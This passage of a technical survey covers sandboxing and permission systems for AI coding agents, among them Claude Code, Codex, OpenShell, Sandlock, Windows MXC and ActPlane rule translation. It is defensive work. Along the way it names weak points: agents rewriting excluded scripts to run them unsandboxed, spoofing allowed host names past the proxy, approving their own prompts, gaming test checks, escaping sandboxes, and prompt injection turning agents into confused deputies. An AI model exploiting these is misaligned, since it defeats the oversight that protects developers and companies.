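An ordinary user normally has to create a user namespace first. Inside it, the process holds all Linux capabilities, but they apply only to what the namespace contains. The process can then reach parts of the kernel that are otherwise closed to ordinary programs, and a flaw in those parts could endanger the whole machine. Ubuntu 24.04 therefore restricts user namespaces by default. Anthropic tells users to install an AppArmor profile that exempts bubblewrap, as does OpenAI's *Sandbox*. If the profile is unavailable, OpenAI suggests turning off Ubuntu's restriction altogether, which removes that protection from the whole machine. Either change requires administrator rights, although the sandbox then runs without them.

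The built-in macOS sandbox is called Seatbelt. A launcher writes a profile of allowed and forbidden operations and starts a command under it, and macOS applies the profile to the command and its child processes. Wiesen notes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can generate a new profile whenever the policy changes. Seatbelt can also block Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another. Claude Code blocks them by default because, according to Anthropic, a command could use them to launch other applications outside the sandbox.

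### A policy with three clauses

Suppose a coding agent may write to its project folder, read the system libraries and reach one domain, the registry from which npm downloads packages. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a format in which a Codex user could write this policy almost word for word:

```toml
[permissions.npm-work.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.npm-work.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
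"." = "write"

[permissions.npm-work.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.npm-work.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

Here `:minimal` stands for the system paths that common tools need, and `:workspace_roots` for the project folder. Different mechanisms can enforce each clause:

| Clause | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the project folder | Mount namespace with this folder writable, or a Landlock write rule | Seatbelt rule for the folder's path |
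| Read system libraries | Mount namespace with their folders read-only, or a Landlock read rule | Seatbelt rule for their paths |
| Reach one domain | Network namespace that leads only to a proxy, which checks the host name | Seatbelt rule that blocks all connections except to the proxy |

The kernel cannot enforce the third clause by itself. A `connect` call contains a numerical address, not a domain name, and many websites may share one address. Landlock's network rules are even coarser, because permission to use port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, covers nearly every website. In Claude Code's sandbox, the kernel therefore blocks every route except the one to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The proxy checks the requested host name against a list.

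Both parts are necessary. Wiesen's first Windows sandbox for Codex used environment variables to send network traffic to a dead address. This stopped most ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the host name the command supplies, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to give an allowed name and reach a different host.

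With this policy, the earlier test script could read the project's source, load its libraries and download a package, but it could not open the login key. The script would also fail because it could not reach its local database. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, "localhost", the name a machine uses for itself, refers to a private network that contains only the command, so the database would appear not to be running.

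### Claude Code and Codex

The defaults of the two coding agents differ mainly in whether the sandbox is on and what it does about the network. The table draws on the documentation of Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and on Wiesen's account:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | no | yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
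| Windows without a Linux subsystem | no sandbox | OpenAI's own design |
| Reading | whole machine except listed paths | almost the whole machine |
| Writing | project and temporary folders | project and temporary folders |
| Network | domains that the user approves | off |

Both defaults let a command read the developer's login key unless the user forbids it. The network restrictions make it harder for the command to send the key elsewhere, but the harness sends the command's output to the model, so a key the command prints still leaves the machine.

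Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside its sandbox, under the harness's permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. A user who wants one boundary around everything can start all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap isolation to an entire process.

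Each agent also protects some files inside the writable project. Codex makes the `.git` folder and its own settings folder read-only. Claude Code does the same for its settings, shell startup files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Without this protection, a confined command could write instructions into these files that a program outside the sandbox would later carry out. This addresses part of the weakness that Li and colleagues found when coding agents could write to their own settings.

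Claude Code can hide passwords and access tokens from a command, or it can give the command a placeholder instead. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value when the command sends a request to an approved host, so the command can log in to a service without holding the secret. Placeholders require the user to let the proxy decrypt the command's traffic. On macOS, Claude Code can use them for secrets in environment variables, but it blocks access to secret files.

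Claude Code and Codex behave differently when a sandbox is unavailable. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs the command without a sandbox by default, but a setting makes it exit instead. On macOS, Codex does not run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy. On Linux, it rejects some combinations of rules that its fallback cannot express.

The design of a sandbox depends heavily on what the operating system provides, as Wiesen's Windows sandbox for Codex shows. Wiesen rejected AppContainer, Windows' own application sandbox, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, while Codex starts shells, compilers and whatever else a task requires. Wiesen also rejected integrity levels, which would have exposed the project to other low-integrity processes, and instead gave the sandbox its own identity. A write succeeds only if both the user's account and the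 sandbox's identity have permission.

Network access still had to be restricted. The Windows firewall could not identify processes by this extra identity, and a rule against `python.exe` would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs. The final version creates two local accounts and blocks outgoing connections for one of them. Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, which Wiesen had hoped to avoid.

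OpenAI permits only the read-only and project-writing modes for its own use of Codex and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In *How we contain Claude across products*, the programmer Simon Willison complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the sandboxes. He praises Anthropic's published overview as an exception.

### OpenShell

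OpenShell is an open-source system for running agents, backed by NVIDIA, Red Hat and several other companies. It combines Landlock, seccomp and a network namespace with a policy engine that examines web requests. An administrator can, for instance, let an agent read from one address on a server but not delete anything there. Red Hat includes an early trial version, labeled a Developer Preview, in OpenShift AI 3.5, its platform for running AI on company servers.

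An OpenShell sandbox starts with no outside access. When the policy engine refuses a connection, its response to the agent includes the host, the port, the program, the fact that a rule is missing, and where to propose one. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and the agent receives the reason for a rejection so that it can request narrower access. An optional mode automatically approves low-risk proposals after four checks, one of which is whether any program would gain the ability to use a stored password or token at a new destination.

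Red Hat claims that a manipulated agent can bypass controls in its own application but not controls in the kernel. Its announcement reports no tests of this, and the claim is too strong, because a flaw in the kernel could defeat all three kernel mechanisms together and the policy engine that decides on web requests is an ordinary program. Red Hat also credits seccomp with preventing an agent from running unexpected programs. A seccomp filter can stop an agent from starting any program, but it cannot distinguish programs by name, so a rule about particular programs needs another mechanism, such as Landlock's right to run files. Anthropic is more cautious about its own product and writes that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary".

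### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for agents that run many short commands. Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce every rule that can be settled before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read. A supervisor handles the remaining decisions and can check the destination of each connection or the arguments of each new program. Sandlock looks up the address of an allowed host only once, when the sandbox starts, so later changes to the domain's records cannot redirect the traffic. If Sandlock cannot make a decision without a race condition, it refuses the operation.

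The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. `npm install` needs the network, but the tests that follow may not, so the harness can supply a function that removes network access as soon as the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn that matching program names can signal when to make such changes but can't serve as a security boundary, because hostile code can rename or replace a tool.

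Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. A stage that reads private data can run without network access and pass its results to a stage that has network access but cannot open the data. This limits the harm from prompt injection, which is greatest when one process has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. But Sandlock does not check what passes between the stages, so a hijacked first stage could still put the private data into its output.

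On a workstation with a six-core AMD processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, for a total of about 6. Docker took 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend about 8 seconds of each minute waiting for Docker, but less than a fifth of a second on Sandlock's overhead. Redis, a database, handled about 75,000 write requests a second with or without Sandlock. The supervisor adds more delay when it has to act, as in a short network exchange, which took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That is still negligible next to the time a call to a language model takes.

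The evidence on security is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and connecting to a host that was not on the list, and all ten had the intended result. This shows that the rules work in ordinary cases, but nobody in the study tried to break out of the sandbox. The design assumes that the kernel, the supervisor and the harness are sound. Wang and Zheng recommend a micro-virtual machine instead when hostile users share a machine.

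### Lists, errors and exceptions

Most of these sandboxes use fixed lists, so network access granted for `npm install` usually remains in place during the tests. A domain list that lets an agent download a library from `github.com` also lets it send data there, and Anthropic warns that such broad domains can be used to steal data.

The kernel's bare error codes can also lead to misleading messages. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a database program that ignores the proxy may report "Temporary failure in name resolution" even though its host is allowed. A Git merge that tries to replace a protected file can fail with "Read-only file system". An agent that takes these messages literally could waste time looking for a network or disk fault that does not exist. When its proxy refuses a connection, Claude Code adds the host's name to the command's result, and OpenShell's responses contain more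 detail. But Landlock still returns a bare error for a forbidden file.

After a failure of this kind, Claude may ask to run the command again without the sandbox. In manual mode the user sees a prompt, unless a permission rule already allows the command. A rule that allows all uses of the download tool `curl`, for example, also lets `curl` run outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI says its sandbox reduces approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them. But each command that fails inside the sandbox brings the prompts back or gives the user a reason to grant a permanent exception.

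Some exceptions undo most of the protection. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic's documentation explains how to exclude Docker commands, which then run with the user's full access. On Linux, it recommends the same for a command that needs a local database, as the test script does. But if the excluded command is a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite it and then run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests adding a rule that makes the user approve each run, and tells the user to review the script every time. A company can forbid the unsandboxed retry for all its developers, but they then have to manually run the commands that fail in the sandbox.

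## Agent accounts, permissions and containers as system services

A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can reach, but most sandboxes still run those commands under the developer's account, so file permissions and system logs treat the agent and the developer as the same user. An operating system can give the agent a separate account, ask the user for permission before the agent opens private data, and provide containers as a standard service so that each harness doesn't have to build its own. Microsoft has been adding all three to Windows 11 since October 2025.

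### Borrowed identity and the confused deputy

When a person signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token, a kernel record of the person's account, groups and privileges. Every process the person starts normally receives a copy. When a process opens a file, the kernel compares the token with the file's access control list (ACL), which lists what each account may do. If an administrator has turned on auditing for that file, Windows also logs the account and the program that opened it.

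An agent that the developer starts from a terminal has the developer's token. If the agent deletes a folder of customer records while the developer is working on something else, the log shows the developer's account and perhaps `node.exe`, a program for running JavaScript that the developer also uses all day. An investigator cannot tell from that entry whether the agent or the developer deleted the folder, so either might be blamed for the other's mistake.

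The agent also has all of the developer's rights, and other people may be able to influence how it uses them. Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was lost. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority.

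Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy. The author of a web page cannot read the developer's files, but the agent can, and text on the page may cause it to read one and send it elsewhere. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are references that carry permissions. If the user had needed to give the compiler a reference carrying the user's own write permission, naming the billing file would not have let the user overwrite it. An agent can't apply this remedy to everything it reads, because the developer's request and the web page both reach the model as text with no permissions attached. Running the agent under a separate account limits the permissions an attacker can exploit, although the model can still confuse the page's text with the developer's request.

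A user can also exploit an agent's authority. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) gives the example of an employee who loses access to company data because their laptop fails the company's security checks, and who then asks an AI agent to fetch something from the inbox. This could work if the agent runs elsewhere or has its own credential, since the check on the laptop would not apply to the agent.

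### Permission prompts on phones and Macs

Phones already separate a program's rights from its user's. When an app requests the contacts list, a system service checks for an earlier decision about that app and that kind of data. If it finds none, the operating system shows the user a prompt and stores the answer. The app cannot answer the prompt itself, and without permission the service withholds the data.

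macOS has a similar service called Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC). It covers the camera, the microphone and the control of other applications, and since 2019 also the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. TCC stores decisions by application, which causes trouble for coding agents. When a command-line program started from the Terminal application opens a protected folder, macOS generally treats the request as Terminal's. The agent therefore gets whatever access the developer has already granted to Terminal, and a new grant for the agent's sake also covers every other command the developer runs there.

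Permission prompts protect only the people who read them. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) studied the permission screens that Android then showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of online survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android later moved to prompts at the moment of use, but it usually asked only the first time. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera et al., 2017) followed 131 people and concluded that asking only the first time works badly because circumstances change. A person may be happy for an app to use their location while it is on the screen but object when it does so in the background.

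Windows Vista asked users for confirmation whenever a program needed administrator rights. In 2008 Microsoft reported that users approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after the first major update. It worried that they were answering out of habit. The figures don't show how much of this was habit, because users probably wanted most of the actions they were asked to approve.

Agents make the problem harder because a coding agent may run dozens of different commands in an hour, while a phone app needs a few permissions that stay the same for years. If the system asked the user to approve each command, the prompts would soon become routine. Asking for access to a whole folder reduces the number of prompts, but the user has to decide before knowing which files the agent will open.

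### The Windows agent account and workspace

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a separate account for agents along with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that uses a PC's applications by clicking, typing and scrolling. The account is a standard one, without administrator rights. Because the agent acts under its own account, Windows can use ordinary ACLs to give it different permissions from the user's, and the logs can record its actions separately. The user shares files with the agent much as they would with a family member who has an account on the same PC.

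The agent works in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the first version is a separate Windows session, like the one Windows creates when a second person signs in. Microsoft chose it because it uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine for common operations. Windows treats the agent as another person in some respects. For example, it may warn that "someone else is still using this PC" if the user shuts down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation.

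The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the PC. In the first preview, the agent could read and write in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Users could limit this access only by having the whole feature turned off. By December 2025, a newer preview asked for consent and let the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, ask every time or never allow it.

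This would protect the private login key from the earlier examples, because Windows users normally keep such keys in a different folder of their profile. It protects ordinary documents less, because the choice covers all six folders together. A user who wants the agent to sort some photographs must also give it access to Documents. Downloads holds files that strangers wrote, and a prompt injection in one of them could lead the agent to alter or copy private documents. The agent can also use any application installed for all users and any folder open to every account on the PC.

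The newer Windows preview also runs local tool servers in the workspace by default if their developers have registered them with Windows, and it asks the user before letting an agent use them. Claude Code leaves local tool servers outside its sandbox.

### Microsoft's principles for agents

Microsoft set out four principles for agents in October 2025. Agents should have their own accounts, start with limited privileges that the user can revoke, carry a signature from a trusted source so that Windows can block bad ones, and follow Microsoft's privacy commitments. The signature requirement helps against a malicious program posing as an agent, but not against prompt injection, which works on a correctly signed agent.

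The support page lists further requirements. An agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and those rights should be "granular, specific and time bound". Users should be able to review a multi-step plan, approve it and watch it run. Windows should be able to check the agent's activities against a tamper-evident log, in which any alteration can be detected. Nobody except the agent's owner, not even the PC's administrator, should have special access to the agent.

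The 2025 previews met these principles only in part. The separate account and session provided real containment, and users could follow the agent's work and take over. But the options for the six folders were neither granular nor limited in time. The principle about administrators is especially hard to meet on Windows, where an administrator can normally take ownership of any file. Microsoft also aimed to have users approve every request for their data and every action. Its "always allow" option departs from that goal, and evidence from phones and Vista suggests that requiring approval every time would produce prompts that people stop reading.

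### What a developer declares in MXC

Copilot Actions suits people who want an agent to operate desktop applications. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is an open-source system that lets developers of other agents confine generated code and commands. It appeared as an early preview in June 2026 and became generally available on Windows 11 in October. A developer states which resources a workload may use, MXC selects a suitable container, and the operating system enforces the limits.

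Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. It needs to change the website's source code and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it should not change that configuration. In the format of the June preview, a developer could declare this policy as follows:

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
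  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\work\\website"],
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\work\\server-config"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 30000
}
```

A real policy would also list the development tools as readable. The harness passes the policy to the MXC library, which converts it into settings for a particular container and starts the command inside it. If the agent then tries to edit the server configuration, Windows should refuse the write, whichever program it uses. A policy can also restrict the clipboard and the display.

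In this example, the agent could still change the production server's configuration indirectly. It is allowed to write to the website's source code, and many companies have a system that automatically installs new source code on the production server. That system runs outside the container, so if it runs a script that the agent added to the project, the script could change the configuration. The deployment system would then be the confused deputy.

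*Microsoft Execution Containers* describes the policy as outside the workload's control, so that generated code cannot grant itself more access. The amount of protection depends on whether the developer puts a single tool, the harness or the entire agent in the container. If the container holds only tools, the harness still chooses each policy from outside, and an attacker who controlled the harness could request a looser one.

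In the documentation for the June preview, Microsoft warned that some generated policies were too permissive and that users should not yet treat any of them as a security boundary. According to the documentation, the preview did not yet support lists of forbidden paths on Windows, nor could it block outgoing connections or filter them by host there. The network line in the policy above would therefore have given no protection on Windows. General availability means that Microsoft now supports MXC for everyday use, but it does not show how well the containers resist attack.

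MXC also runs on Linux and macOS, where by default it uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt respectively, as Claude Code and Codex do. On Windows, the documentation for its process containers covers AppContainer, which Wiesen had rejected for Codex. Codex nevertheless supports MXC now. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and OpenShell among the first products to support MXC, and Claude Code among those that will follow. Millward also reports that when missing permissions prevent a task, an agent can explain this, choose a safe alternative, or ask the user or an administrator for access where the product supports this.

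### Process isolation and session isolation

Windows offers two main kinds of MXC container, which Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes:

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | In the user's own environment, behind a restricted process boundary | In a separate Windows session |
| Account | The user's | A distinct account for the agent |
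| Main restriction | Files and network destinations outside the policy | The same, plus the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices |
| Intended use | Short commands from a coding agent | Long-running work, or many processes at once |
| Identity in the logs | The user's, unless Windows adds a tag | The agent's |

Process isolation starts quickly, which matters when a coding agent runs one short command after another. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent was an early user.

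Programs on the same desktop can often draw misleading windows or send keystrokes to one another, and file rules do not prevent this. An agent on the user's desktop might therefore press the "approve" button on its own permission prompt. Session isolation runs the agent in a separate session, where it cannot interfere with the user's desktop in these ways. The initial version had no interactive desktop, so it did not suit agents that need to click through applications.

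Both kinds still depend on the same Windows kernel. Microsoft acknowledged in June that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes, and planned a stronger option based on small virtual machines.

### Attributing actions to an agent

Session isolation makes attribution fairly simple. Windows gives the session either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. Each process in the session has a token for that identity, and Windows attributes all activity from the container to it. If the agent deletes the customer records, Windows logs the deletion under the agent's account, and an administrator can disable that account without locking out the developer.

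A typical coding agent's actions are harder to attribute because it runs in the developer's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* states that Windows can tag an agent's processes and tokens, and that Entra "will help" distinguish its actions from a person's. Such a tag could mark the entry for `node.exe` as the agent's while leaving the developer's own uses of the program unmarked. The tag alone would not change which files the process can open, because the process still runs under the developer's account.

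Even a separate account identifies only the agent. If the agent deletes the records, the account name does not show whether the developer asked for this, the instruction came from a web page, or the model made a mistake. When an agent asks a program outside the container to act for it, the log may record that program's account instead of the agent's, and an investigator then needs further records to trace the action back to the agent.

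### Company policies and what has shipped

If each harness sets its own container policy, a company has to trust every harness its employees install. Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, is meant to let an administrator set the policy instead. Nair describes a policy that can apply to every known agent that uses MXC, or only to selected ones. For each folder, the administrator chooses no access, read-only access, or read and write access. The policy also determines whether an agent may use an MXC container. If the policy works as intended, it is a form of mandatory control.

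In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) described these policies as "rolling out" for supported agents. Three days later Nair reported that they were still in private preview and covered only process isolation. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a review of that month's announcements for administrators, Burgerhout (2026) found that almost all the announced features were previews, and treated the private previews as a sign of Microsoft's direction rather than something to plan a rollout around.

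| Feature | Latest announced status |
|---|---|
| Agent account and workspace for Copilot Actions | Preview for Windows testers, from November 2025 |
| MXC on Windows 11 | Generally available, October 2026 |
| MXC session isolation | Experimental in the June 2026 preview |
| Intune policies for MXC | Private preview, process isolation only, November 2026 |
| Intune policy against unapproved agents | Public preview, November 2026 |
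| Entra's help in telling agents from users | "Soon", as of October 2026 |
| Small virtual machines and Linux containers on Windows | Planned in June 2026, with experimental code |
| MXC in Microsoft's cloud PCs for agents | Planned in June 2026 |

Unlike a container, the policy against unapproved agents restricts the whole PC. If Intune finds a forbidden agent, it marks the PC as noncompliant, and Entra blocks the PC from company data until the user removes the agent. Burgerhout points out that companies already use this mechanism for PCs with outdated software or missing encryption. However, the policy identifies programs by the product codes of their Windows installer packages, so it would miss an agent installed through npm, which has no such code.

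### Apple and Google

Apple and Google document a different approach, in which an application offers specific actions to an agent. With Apple's App Intents, a developer can declare an action, such as creating an invoice, that Siri or the Shortcuts application can run. The developer can require the user to unlock the device or confirm the action first. Google's AppFunctions for Android also lets applications declare functions, and a program needs a special permission to call them.

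A declared action is easier to control than a series of clicks, because the system can identify what the agent is requesting. "Create an invoice for 200 dollars" is also a more useful permission prompt than a request to open the Documents folder. But relying on declared actions limits an agent to what the developers of other applications have chosen to offer, which would be too little for a coding agent that has to run arbitrary commands.

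An agent app on Android has its own Linux account, like any other app. It can lose much of that separation if the user enables it as an accessibility service, a kind of program that helps people with disabilities use their phones. Such a service can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. If it presses "send" in the mail app, the mail goes out under the user's name. On a Mac, TCC stores permission decisions separately for each application, but the applications normally all run under the user's account. MXC adds Seatbelt's restrictions on the Mac, but its session isolation is available only on Windows.

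### Actions at remote services

A local account or container does not control what a remote service lets an agent do. Suppose an MXC policy lets a coding agent connect to the company's code server, and the agent has an access token, a secret string that the server accepts in place of a password. Once Windows allows the encrypted connection, the server alone decides, based on the token, whether the agent may read, change or delete a project. If the developer created the token for personal use, the server gives the agent all the token's rights and records the agent's actions as the developer's, even if the agent has its own account on the PC.

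The service itself has to limit what an agent can do there, unless a proxy examines each request, as in OpenShell. For example, a company can give the agent its own account on the code server, or a token that works for one project and expires after an hour. Entra can apply similar limits to services that rely on it for identity, but many outside services don't rely on it.

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a trade-off Microsoft faced with an agent that looks after cloud systems. Having a person review each action made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials, which remain valid between tasks, let it work alone at greater risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the runtime around it. Such a runtime can hold the credential itself, as Claude Code's proxy does with its placeholders, and use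 it only for permitted requests. If the agent can read an access token, it can send the token through any connection the policy allows, and the recipient may be able to use it from a computer where the policy does not apply.

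## Turning written instructions into rules a kernel can check

SELinux, sandboxes and containers enforce rules about files, programs and connections, but developers usually instruct their agents in ordinary English, in a project file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that the harness passes to the model. The model follows most of these instructions, but it can stop following one during a long task, and a prompt injection can override them. The kernel can enforce an instruction only after someone translates it into a rule about files, programs or connections.

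### From a sentence to a rule

"Run the tests before committing" does not specify which command runs the tests, whether a failed run counts, or whether the agent must run them again after another edit. The kernel needs all of this. Zheng and colleagues designed a rule language for ActPlane, their kernel enforcement system. In that language, a rule for the JavaScript project might read:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
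rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.js"
  because "Run npm test first."
```

The rule stops any `git commit` by Claude Code, or by a program it started, unless `npm test` has succeeded since the last change to a JavaScript file. Neither npm nor JavaScript appears in the English sentence, so the translator has to find both in the project. The rule is still not quite what the developer meant, because an agent could edit the test entry in `package.json` so that `npm test` succeeds without testing anything, and then commit.

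### What developers put in instruction files

Zheng and colleagues studied a May 2026 snapshot of 64 popular public GitHub repositories to find out how much of this translation agents would need. Their instruction files contained 2,116 statements. About a third only described the project. The other 1,361 were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do.

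| What the policy concerns | Share of policies | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One system event | 29% | "Never modify upstream source code." |
| Several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

ActPlane's rules cover the 607 policies in the last two rows. Programs that check source code are better suited to policies about file contents. Policies that depend on several events are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

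Of the policies studied, 17% concern only reasoning or style, and the other 1,127 involve something a computer system could observe. Only 26.4% of these 1,127 are self-contained, meaning that they name every command and path a check would need. 64.2% depend on knowledge of the project, such as where the "upstream source code" is, and 9.4% depend on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval." Most of the self-contained policies are about file contents. The study's figures imply that only about 13% of the 607 policies within ActPlane's reach are self-contained, so a fixed list of rules written in advance would cover few of them.

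Language models split the files into statements and labelled each one. A script checked that they had skipped no text, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the result. People then reviewed 100 statements and found all the labels correct. The true error rate could still be about 3%, because the sample was small, and seeing the models' labels made the reviewers more likely to agree with them. Errors on that scale would not change the overall findings.

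The choice of repositories limits the findings more. Zheng and colleagues favoured recent projects that build AI agents, and public repositories would not contain rules such as a bank's on customer records. Personal assistants do much of their work through remote mail and calendar services, where the local kernel can observe very little. The developers were also writing for a model, which can fill in gaps, and might have been more precise if they had expected a kernel to enforce their instructions.

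### Who should write the rule

An administrator can write rules that neither the developer nor the agent can relax. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describes a format for such rules in Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. A company could use it to forbid reading the folder that holds private login keys, require fresh approval for every `git push`, and allow `npm test` without a prompt. Copilot checks these permission rules itself but relies on the operating system to enforce the sandbox settings in the same file.

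The administrator knows the company's obligations but is unlikely to know what "the full test suite" means in each of several hundred projects, so GitHub lets a company delegate selected settings to its teams. A user who belongs to several teams gets the least restrictive of those teams' settings, within limits the company has fixed (GitHub, 2026). One lenient team can therefore loosen a setting for people who also work in a strict one.

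Users know what they want done, and only they can give the approval that some policies require. But few could write a rule about system events, and they tend to approve what an agent asks for. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

A separate model can write rules before the agent starts, when no web page or downloaded file could have influenced it. Zheng and colleagues tried this on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that required an unsafe action, such as sending out credentials. The model read only the task descriptions. It wrote rules for 303 tasks and none for the other 58, whose descriptions named nothing the operating system could observe. The rules stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that had occurred without them, but they also triggered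 in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without them.

These tasks suited the method because the danger was part of the request. A prompt injection usually arrives later, in material the rule-writing model has not seen. To identify which command runs the tests, that model would also have to read the repository, which would expose it to any text strangers have put there.

Zheng and colleagues want the agent doing the task to write many of the rules itself, because it has already read the repository. The agent would then be setting its own limits, so ActPlane relies on the agent's rules only to catch mistakes and does not let the agent use them to weaken rules loaded before it started.

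An administrator can write the prohibitions that are the same everywhere, such as the one on login keys, and leave project-specific details to the agent. "Run the tests before committing" doesn't fit this division well, because a company may want to require it, but the rule is only as reliable as the agent if the agent supplies the test command.

### The translation test

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model could translate all 607 policies. A Codex agent running GPT-5.5 read each policy, the repository and a reference for the rule language, and then wrote a rule. If the compiler reported a syntax error, the agent could try once more. All 607 rules compiled, two of them on the second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost about $0.028 per policy, or $17 in total.

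Zheng and colleagues estimate that paying a software engineer to write one rule would cost roughly $11. Their comparison with the cost of using a model leaves out review, and having a person check every rule would cost far more than having the model write it. In the translated rules, 66% of clauses only notify the agent, 29% block an operation and 5% end the process.

Successful compilation shows only that a rule is well formed. The compiler would accept a rule with the wrong test command, a folder that does not exist, or no way to express the policy. One policy that is hard to express is "Never push to main directly", which the study counts as self-contained. ActPlane's language can match a program and one of its arguments, so a rule on the `git` command can forbid every push, or every `git` command that mentions `main`, including the harmless one that switches to that branch. The second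 rule would also miss a plain `git push`, which sends the current branch without naming it.

Two model agents cross-checked all the translations, and people reviewed 100 of them. Running the rules is a better test. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 translated 38 of the policies, and Zheng and colleagues applied the resulting rules to agents that either followed or broke them. The system wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 compliant runs, 17 times because the rules were too broad. Some compliant runs were designed to resemble violations, so everyday work should produce fewer false alarms.

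The same rules detected 77.2% of the violations. When the model was given evidence of what the rules had missed and revised them once, detection rose to 94.7%. However, Zheng and colleagues reran only the cases that had failed, so the result does not show how the revised rules would handle new violations or whether they would cause more false alarms. Outside an experiment, somebody would also have to notice a missed violation before the model could revise the rules to catch it.

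### Permissions for tasks nobody has foreseen

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this principle is harder to apply to agents. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent works from a request in ordinary language that may change at any time, so there is no fixed program to inspect.

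In one example, a developer asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to GitLab or to the developer's browser session. The developer then asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent no longer needs to write in the comment box.

A system could erase the agent's context and set its permissions from the new request alone. That is safe, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If the system keeps the context, text a stranger wrote in the issue may influence which permissions the agent gets next. Christodorescu and colleagues propose policy languages precise enough for a program to calculate how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges. This could reveal that a request for a summary had produced permission to delete a project.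 Predicting the right policy remains an open problem.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permissions and letting it obtain more temporarily. The agent's owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope. Each additional permission expires after a time and uses part of a budget that slowly refills. The model can see how much of the budget a permission would use before it chooses how to proceed. This matters because models often take more privilege than they need. In a test the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the budget, so the limits don't depend on the model choosing to use fewer permissions.

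The price rises with the power of what the agent borrows and with how close it is to a forbidden combination. Suppose a company forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things. If P is this set of three properties and Π is the set the session has acquired so far, the price includes a multiplier

s = 1 / (1 − |P ∩ Π| / |P|).

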